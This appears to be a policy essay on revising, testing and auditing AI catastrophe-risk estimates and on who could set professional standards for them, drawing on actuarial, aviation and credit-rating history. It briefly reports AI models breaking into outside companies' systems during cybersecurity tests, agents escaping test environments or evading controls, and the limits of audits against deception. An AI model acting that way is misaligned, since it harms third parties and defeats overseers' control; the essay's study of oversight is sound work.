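Most companies and regulators revise documents on a schedule. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could finish a much more capable model a week after a report, and readers would rely on the old estimate for months. At other times little may change, and staff will spend weeks confirming old numbers.

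An estimator who keeps an assumption register can decide when to revise it based on the evidence. They might reopen an entry when a new model passes a test that the old one failed, a safeguard fails, an attack takes a route missing from the risk model, or a published trial measures the parameter directly. They need to rework only the affected entries, but they have to recalculate the whole result.

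These triggers work only if somebody notices the event. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that for 11 months it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating had depended on a safeguard that was partly missing throughout that time. An entry for that assumption could have required a daily automatic test of whether the filters still caught a known dangerous request.

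Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anyone who had used the July count as a parameter would have had to raise it by a third.

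Scheduled reviews are still useful, because slow changes may never set off a trigger and a company under pressure may decide that a trigger hasn't occurred. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising for misalignment risk than an assessment of one model at its public release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. It is probably best to revise assumptions when a trigger occurs and to set a deadline for checking the rest.

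When an estimate is revised, the old version should stay available so that readers can see whether the estimate changed because of new evidence or because someone disliked the answer. METR does this with its own reviews. When Anthropic was about to correct its report on automated research, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

### Testing parts of the model

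An estimator can test some parameters by experiment. Uplift trials do this for biology, and researchers can do the same for cyberattacks by letting AI agents attack practice networks. The test is more convincing if the estimator publishes a prediction beforehand.

In the register, the estimator predicts a 40% success rate against live defenders. Suppose a laboratory then runs 40 attacks and eight succeed, or 20%. If the true rate were 40%, a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time, so the estimator should abandon that value. The low end of the range, 25%, remains plausible because it would produce eight or fewer successes about 30% of the time. Changing the success rate to 25% lowers the expected loss from $60 million to $37.5 million. The experiment has improved only this one number in the model, and only for the kind of network and defenders that the laboratory used.

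In backtesting, the estimator runs the risk model on a past year and compares the result with what happened. This checks several parameters together, so a model might match last year's total losses by overestimating the number of attacks and underestimating the damage from each, then fail when only one of the two changes. Jackson and colleagues report that backtesting is difficult for AI because sources disagree widely about how much damage an incident did. Databases of software flaws also tend not to record whether an attacker used AI.

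Where outcomes are too rare for either method, estimators sometimes point out that their result barely changes when they vary the inputs. This stability helps show whether a decision depends on a disputed number, but it is weak evidence that the model is right, because sensitivity analysis can only explore possibilities already in the model. Suppose a model gives a 3% to 7% chance of a break-in under every setting tried, but omits the possibility that employees sell passwords. If that route independently works 10% of the time, the true chance is between 13% and 16%, outside the model's range.

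### Confidential incident reports

Aviation has a good system for finding possibilities that modellers forget. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach and flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

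The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to issue warnings across the industry.

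A similar system for AI would let an engineer report, without identifying themselves or their company, that an agent had escaped its test environment. Other companies could look for the same problem, and estimators could add the route to risk models that lacked it.

Analysts should be much more careful about treating the number of reports as the frequency of incidents, since a rise may only reflect better reporting. Jackson and colleagues raise the related concern that developers may publicise successes and not failures. AI incidents can also go unnoticed, a problem aviation mostly lacks because pilots usually know about near misses. Anthropic's staff didn't know about the fourth break-in until they searched the records again, about seven months after it happened.

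### Why none of these checks validates the whole estimate

When an estimate multiplies several numbers, checking only some of them can leave the result almost as uncertain as before. Suppose the expected number of disasters per year is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the share of successes that become disasters. Experiments might establish the chance of success to within 20%. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 a year, the result is still uncertain by a factor of at least 100. Incident reports would narrow that range only a little, because they cover only the attempts that somebody noticed and reported.

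Testing the steps separately also doesn't show how they depend on one another or whether the model has the right steps. Even if a professional team like Florida's checked the code, evidence and reasoning behind an estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

Only actual outcomes could test the final estimate. Several years without a catastrophe would barely distinguish one low estimate from another, and by the time a longer record existed, the AI systems the estimates were based on would be out of date.

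## Who could set and enforce a standard for AI risk estimates

If an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is bad, outcomes are unlikely to show it in time to be useful, so readers have to trust the people who made and reviewed it. A standard of practice helps only if someone can make those people follow it. As of December 2026, no organisation has that power over people who estimate AI risk.

### What makes a standard binding

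Professions whose members generally follow their standards tend to have:

- entry requirements, such as examinations and supervised experience
- a duty to the public that ranks above the duty to the client
- standards written by people who don't depend on the members or their clients
- review of important work by a second practitioner
- a disciplinary process that can suspend or expel members
- a law or a customer that requires a member's signature.

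The other conditions are much less effective without a required signature. American insurers must file an actuary's opinion on whether they have set aside enough money for claims. An insurer that dislikes its actuary's answer can hire another actuary, but the replacement must follow the same standards or risk losing the right to sign. An AI company that dislikes an estimate can get another from someone who answers to no professional body, or write its own.

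The duty to the public matters most when a client wants to keep an estimate private. Suppose a company hires an outside estimator, who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 5%, and the company then shelves the report and publishes its own figure of 1%. The estimator may have to stay silent if their only duty is to the client, but a profession that puts the public ahead of the client can require them to tell a regulator.

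### Why Britain took standard-setting away from actuaries

British actuaries wrote their own technical standards until the near-collapse of Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer. For about three decades, Equitable sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum income for each pound saved. Suppose a customer has saved £10,000 and is guaranteed £1,000 a year. If £10,000 buys £1,200 a year on the open market, the guarantee costs the insurer nothing. If interest rates fall and people live longer, so that £10,000 buys only £700 a year, the insurer needs about £14,300 to provide the guaranteed income. An actuary who assumed that interest rates would stay high could treat the guarantee as costing almost nothing.

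Rates fell, and Equitable tried to recover the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against it. The company closed to new customers that December and later cut the value of existing customers' savings. For much of the 1990s, Roy Ranson had been both its chief executive and the actuary responsible for monitoring its finances.

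After an official inquiry into the affair, the government asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to examine the whole profession. In HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005), Morris concluded that self-regulation had failed to protect the public. Critics said the profession's standards were weak, ambiguous and in some cases dominated by commercial interests, and left contentious questions unresolved. Nobody actively monitored whether actuaries followed them. Many clients admitted they didn't scrutinise the advice they bought, and they put fewer than one in ten contracts out to tender in any year.

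Morris rejected continued self-regulation because it was unlikely to restore confidence. He also rejected handing the job to the state's insurance and pension regulators, who might write standards into legislation that is slow to change and would not cover actuaries working in other fields. A new regulator just for actuaries seemed too expensive for a profession with 4,500 fully qualified practising members. He chose independent oversight, with the profession still running much of its own affairs.

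The profession had offered to set up a partly independent standards board, similar to the American one. Morris thought this would be an improvement and acknowledged that such boards were seen as successful in other countries, but he worried that large actuarial firms would appear to have too much influence. He proposed a board inside the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants. Actuaries would hold most of the seats, alongside people representing clients, consumers and regulators, and the board would publish its reasoning and its members' dissents. The two actuarial professional bodies supported the plan. The Financial Reporting Council's *Actuarial Standards and Regulation* records that the Treasury then asked the council to take on the work.

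Morris also proposed that actuaries answer first to regulators, then to their profession and then to the client. Under that order, the estimator whose 5% figure the company shelved would have a duty to report it if the regulator had asked to hear about such risks.

Morris's review is mainly evidence about why people stop trusting a profession that writes its own rules, because he didn't test whether independent standards produce better estimates. People would probably lose trust sooner with AI, because so many of the specialists work for the companies whose risks they would estimate. There are also almost certainly far fewer than 4,500 AI risk specialists, so a standards board for AI would make more sense inside an existing regulator than as a new body.

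### Who could write the standard

Several organisations have some of the necessary powers or knowledge, but none has enough of both.

| Candidate | Rules on estimating risk | Can discipline estimators | Independent of AI developers | Can require an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial bodies | Detailed, mainly for insurance and pensions | Yes, their members | Largely | Only where a law reserves work for actuaries |
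| BCS and the UK AI Assurance Consortium | None yet | BCS can discipline its members | Partly | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Descriptions of what its members do | No | No | No |
| ISO and European standards committees | General guidance | No | Partly | Only if a law or customer relies on their standards |
| Independent evaluators and auditors | Each has its own methods | Only through other professions, such as accountancy | Varies | No |
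| UK AI Security Institute | Plans for technical best practice | No | Yes, but needs their cooperation | No |

Actuarial bodies come closest to being able to set and enforce a standard for AI risk estimates. They examine entrants, and their standards already cover modelling, sparse data and reliance on experts. In the United States, a separate board investigates complaints and recommends penalties to the bodies that can expel members. But actuaries aren't trained to judge a hacking test or a virology trial. An actuary could lead the calculation for an estimate of AI-assisted cybercrime if a security specialist took responsibility for the assumptions about each step of an attack. It would be harder to justify putting an actuary in charge of estimating the risk of losing control of an AI system.

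The UK is trying to build a new profession of AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is safe and works as intended. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the government launched the consortium in partnership with BCS, the chartered institute for IT. According to BCS, the consortium's tasks for its first year are a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on what information assessors need from their clients. That guidance could help estimators get evidence, but none of the three tasks covers how to turn evidence into a probability. BCS can expel a member who breaks its code, but nobody has to join BCS to assess an AI system.

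The trade association techUK is helping the consortium and expects a certification scheme to follow, probably starting with AI auditing. Its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* reports that the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement. Better measurements would improve the inputs to a risk estimate even if the code of ethics had no effect.

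The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers founded and support, has better access to the companies' methods. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes assessors who check a developer's own work, those who test the same claim by different methods, and those who supply expertise the developer lacks. A standard that requires review by a second practitioner could use this distinction. A reviewer who only repeats the developer's calculation can catch an arithmetic error but will probably miss a bad choice of model. However, the forum mainly describes its members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", and it can't discipline anyone.

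Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA examines brokers and can fine them or bar them from the industry. It has these powers because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. An AI body that companies could leave whenever they liked could copy FINRA's structure but would have little of its power.

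International standards committees reach many countries, but their standards mostly address organisations. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and IEC 31010 describes dozens of risk assessment techniques, including Delphi and Bayesian networks. Neither limits which assumptions an estimator may defend. The joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is working mainly on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, not on catastrophes from general-purpose models. Companies could still have a strong reason to follow a future European standard, because the AI Act presumes that companies following an officially recognised standard comply with the rules it covers. ISO standards typically take about three years to write, so they suit rules on documentation better than rules on particular tests.

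Evaluators such as METR have the most practical experience of reviewing AI companies' risk claims, and SaferAI has published a full method for estimating them. But they don't share a standard, and a company can refuse them access. Accounting firms already have shared professional standards and ways to enforce them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This can show that a safeguard works, but an estimator would still need to determine how much it reduces the chance of a disaster.

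Government institutes have expertise and no commercial interest. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute, part of the UK government, says it isn't trying to impose requirements, and it couldn't do so without new legislation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it depends on companies' goodwill even to test their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it took 17 days to restore access. Estimators who rely on the institute's tests could lose a key source of evidence for political reasons.

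Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help define requirements for assurance firms and that the UK's national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. This would separate the people who write the rules from those who check compliance, as Morris wanted. The United States has so far favoured voluntary guidance too. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three agencies have published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade controls during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government, which might give estimators better data on precursors.

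### The four AI Assurance Levels

Even a well-qualified auditor can check only what the company lets them see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off, and a small amount of internal information | Some errors about one system |
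| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Internal safety documents, samples of training and test logs, and staff from several departments | More errors, including tests that the company ran differently from how it described them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The model's internal workings and any other area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making | Active attempts to deceive, with enough confidence to support a treaty |

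Auditors have carried out early pilots at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that level as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. Audits at the two highest levels are not yet possible, so no current audit can rule out deliberate deception by a company.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is safe while the company's own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. A correct finding can also become outdated within days if the company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change, much as an event reopens an entry in an assumption register.

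The levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, which is different from confidence in a probability. In the earlier ransomware example, an AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the tests on undefended networks and confirm the AI agent's success rate. The estimator's reduction for defenders would still be a judgement, and even an AAL-4 auditor with complete access to the developer couldn't observe how future victims would defend themselves. A standard for risk estimates would have to specify what evidence that judgement needs.

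### Who pays the estimator

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show what can go wrong when an organisation chooses and pays its own assessor. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, and regulators let banks hold less capital against those securities. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

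A simplified security shows how much could depend on whether defaults are assumed to be independent. It holds 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and its safest investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, those investors lose money about 0.08% of the time. But suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall nationally. If prices fall, 40% of borrowers default; otherwise, 6.7% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but the safest investors now lose money about 10% of the time, more than 100 times as often. The agencies' models allowed for some connection between defaults, but far too little.

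Honest mistakes explain part of this failure, but there are also signs of bias. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), the finance researchers John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 securities built from bundles of debt. They found that a leading agency often gave triple-A ratings to a larger share of a bundle than its own model supported. These upward adjustments were largest where the model supported the smallest share, and the securities with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. One would expect this pattern if the agency was trying to please its customers, though it doesn't prove that it was.

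A company can also get a biased result from honest estimators by choosing among them. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and each estimator is equally likely to report 0.5%, 1% or 2%. A company that consults three and publishes only the lowest answer will report 0.5% about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup>). A standard could prevent this by requiring estimators to register each job before they start and the company to disclose every result. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for the same purpose.

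Rotating estimators makes them less dependent on one client. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. But each new auditor has to learn the business. Because so few people are qualified to assess advanced AI, rotating the person in charge would be easier than rotating the whole organisation.

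Random assignment goes further because the company can't choose its assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a study published in 2013. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

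This is the best evidence here that payment rules matter, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The rechecks would also be harder to copy, because nobody can measure the true probability of an AI catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions. A regulator could instead assign a second estimator at random and investigate large differences between the two estimates. Developers would pay into the central fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue.

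A standard should also stop people from auditing their own advice. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Desai warns of a similar conflict when a firm assesses AI controls that it helped to design. For pensions, Morris would have allowed an actuary to advise both a plan's trustees and the employer if all three agreed that there was no material conflict. Any of them could end the arrangement. Such consent would be a poor safeguard for AI, because the people at risk from a catastrophe aren't party to the contract.

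### The White House accord

These questions became urgent when American AI companies agreed to hire auditors. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the one-page agreement that several companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The agreement carries no penalties, and no government agency supervises it.

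Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, but set no date for the auditors to finish their work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, which is weaker than a promise.

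Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a large team for a year while another paid for a two-week review, and both would have met their commitment. The criticism is sound, though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* takes the opposite view and supports letting companies choose auditors that the government has not licensed, because licensing can exclude good newcomers and preserve outdated methods. Cato also argues that public promises give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to punish companies that break them, and that audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. These arguments are reasonable for ordinary losses but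 weaker for a catastrophe, since a court would rule after the damage was done. Rating agencies also had reputations to protect and could face lawsuits, yet they gave triple-A ratings to bad securities.

### What could make a signature compulsory

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluations. Neither the law nor the Code of Practice requires a qualified person to sign a company's risk estimate.

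The Commission could move towards such a requirement without a new law. When it asks a company for information, it could ask who made the estimate, what qualifications they had and whether anyone independent had reviewed it. The next version of the Code could ask signatories to use an estimator who follows a recognised standard, although signing would still be voluntary. The Commission could fine a company for a poor assessment, but only a professional body could stop the person who wrote it from writing another for a different company.

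In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
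- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

Schiff's bill offers the most direct way to require a signed risk estimate, because a regulator that approves releases could refuse applications without one. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would work less directly. A developer facing a lawsuit would want to show that a qualified person had followed a recognised standard, so it might pay for a signed estimate even if no law required one. But if courts treated the signature as a complete defence, developers would look for the most lenient signer.

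Other governments may act first. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Australia plans to make advanced AI companies allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and significant penalties. The government hasn't published a draft law, so it could still include qualifications for evaluators. The UK has no comparable plan in force. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including undefined risk thresholds and no independent verification of safety claims. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk society should accept, which would leave estimators to supply only the probability.

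Insurers and large customers can also require a signed risk estimate. In the 1760s London's marine insurers began publishing a register that graded ships by condition. The inspection societies that grew out of such registers now write technical rules for ships, and a shipowner who ignores them may struggle to get insurance. An AI insurer could likewise refuse cover, or charge more, unless a qualified person had signed an estimate under an agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments similarly require audits of the advanced AI they buy.

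Insurers only need estimates of losses they might have to pay. If a policy excludes biological attacks, for example, the insurer has little reason to ask about the risk of a pandemic. A requirement to estimate the worst catastrophes would therefore have to come from governments.

### The case that a profession is premature

A profession needs agreed knowledge before it can examine candidates. An examiner can mark an actuarial student's calculation of a credibility weight, but nobody could write an equally fair question about the chance of losing control of an AI system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as relatively immature, with little scientific consensus to draw on. An examination set now might mainly test whether candidates shared the examiners' opinions.

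There are also too few qualified people. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* counts more than 12,000 people in the UK's AI assurance sector, but reports that the sector is short of the right mix of skills and has no agreed competence framework or professional body to uphold standards. Those people check all kinds of AI systems, and the Frontier Model Forum found few organisations that could do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. A disciplinary panel drawn from such a small group would often consist of the accused person's colleagues or competitors.

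The most serious danger is that readers may take a signed estimate of 0.5% as settled even if another competent member would have signed 10%. Credit ratings became more dangerous when regulators built them into their rules, because investors then had less reason to check for themselves. A legal monopoly on signing estimates could make this worse by excluding critics. Morris accepted actuaries' monopoly on signing certain pension and life insurance valuations only because others lacked their skills at the time, and he wanted the government to keep it under review.

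Software engineers have already debated whether their profession should be licensed. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. American licensing boards still introduced a professional examination in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers or laws required the licence, so most engineers had no reason to get one, and the low number doesn't prove that the field lacked the knowledge to support licensing.

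Supporters of a profession can reply that waiting for agreement may prevent it, because professional bodies create common training, collect cases and give members a reason to compare methods. Meanwhile, the companies' own habits may become the accepted practice that the EU's Code relies on. This is a good argument for starting a society that trains people and publishes worked examples, but it doesn't yet justify giving the society's members the exclusive right to sign.

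### Starting with disclosure duties

A legislature can require companies to disclose the assumptions behind their AI risk estimates even if there is no agreement yet on who is qualified to choose them. A regulator could check that a company's assumption register was complete without deciding whether the estimate was right. The people responsible for the assumptions wouldn't need a licence but would have to state their qualifications and financial ties.

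California has taken part of this approach with SB 53. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues explain that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. If the summaries that companies publish included their assumptions, researchers could see which choices vary most and which ones no company can justify, and a future standard could begin with those.

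Disclosure alone would not help people challenge technical advice they can't follow, a weakness Morris would have recognised. A disclosure law would therefore work better if it also gave an independent reviewer access to the confidential evidence and the right to publish an opinion. The reviewer could come from any suitable field. Morris similarly proposed that general insurers take advice from an approved person with the right skills, who need not be an actuary.

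A regulator could use the disclosures to test whether the field was ready for compulsory signatures. It could give several qualified teams the same confidential file, ask them to estimate the same harm, and then ask reviewers which assumptions were indefensible. If the reviewers mostly agreed, there would be a standard that examiners could test and a disciplinary panel could enforce. Estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime could probably pass this test first, since the teams could also compare their answers with the next year's losses.
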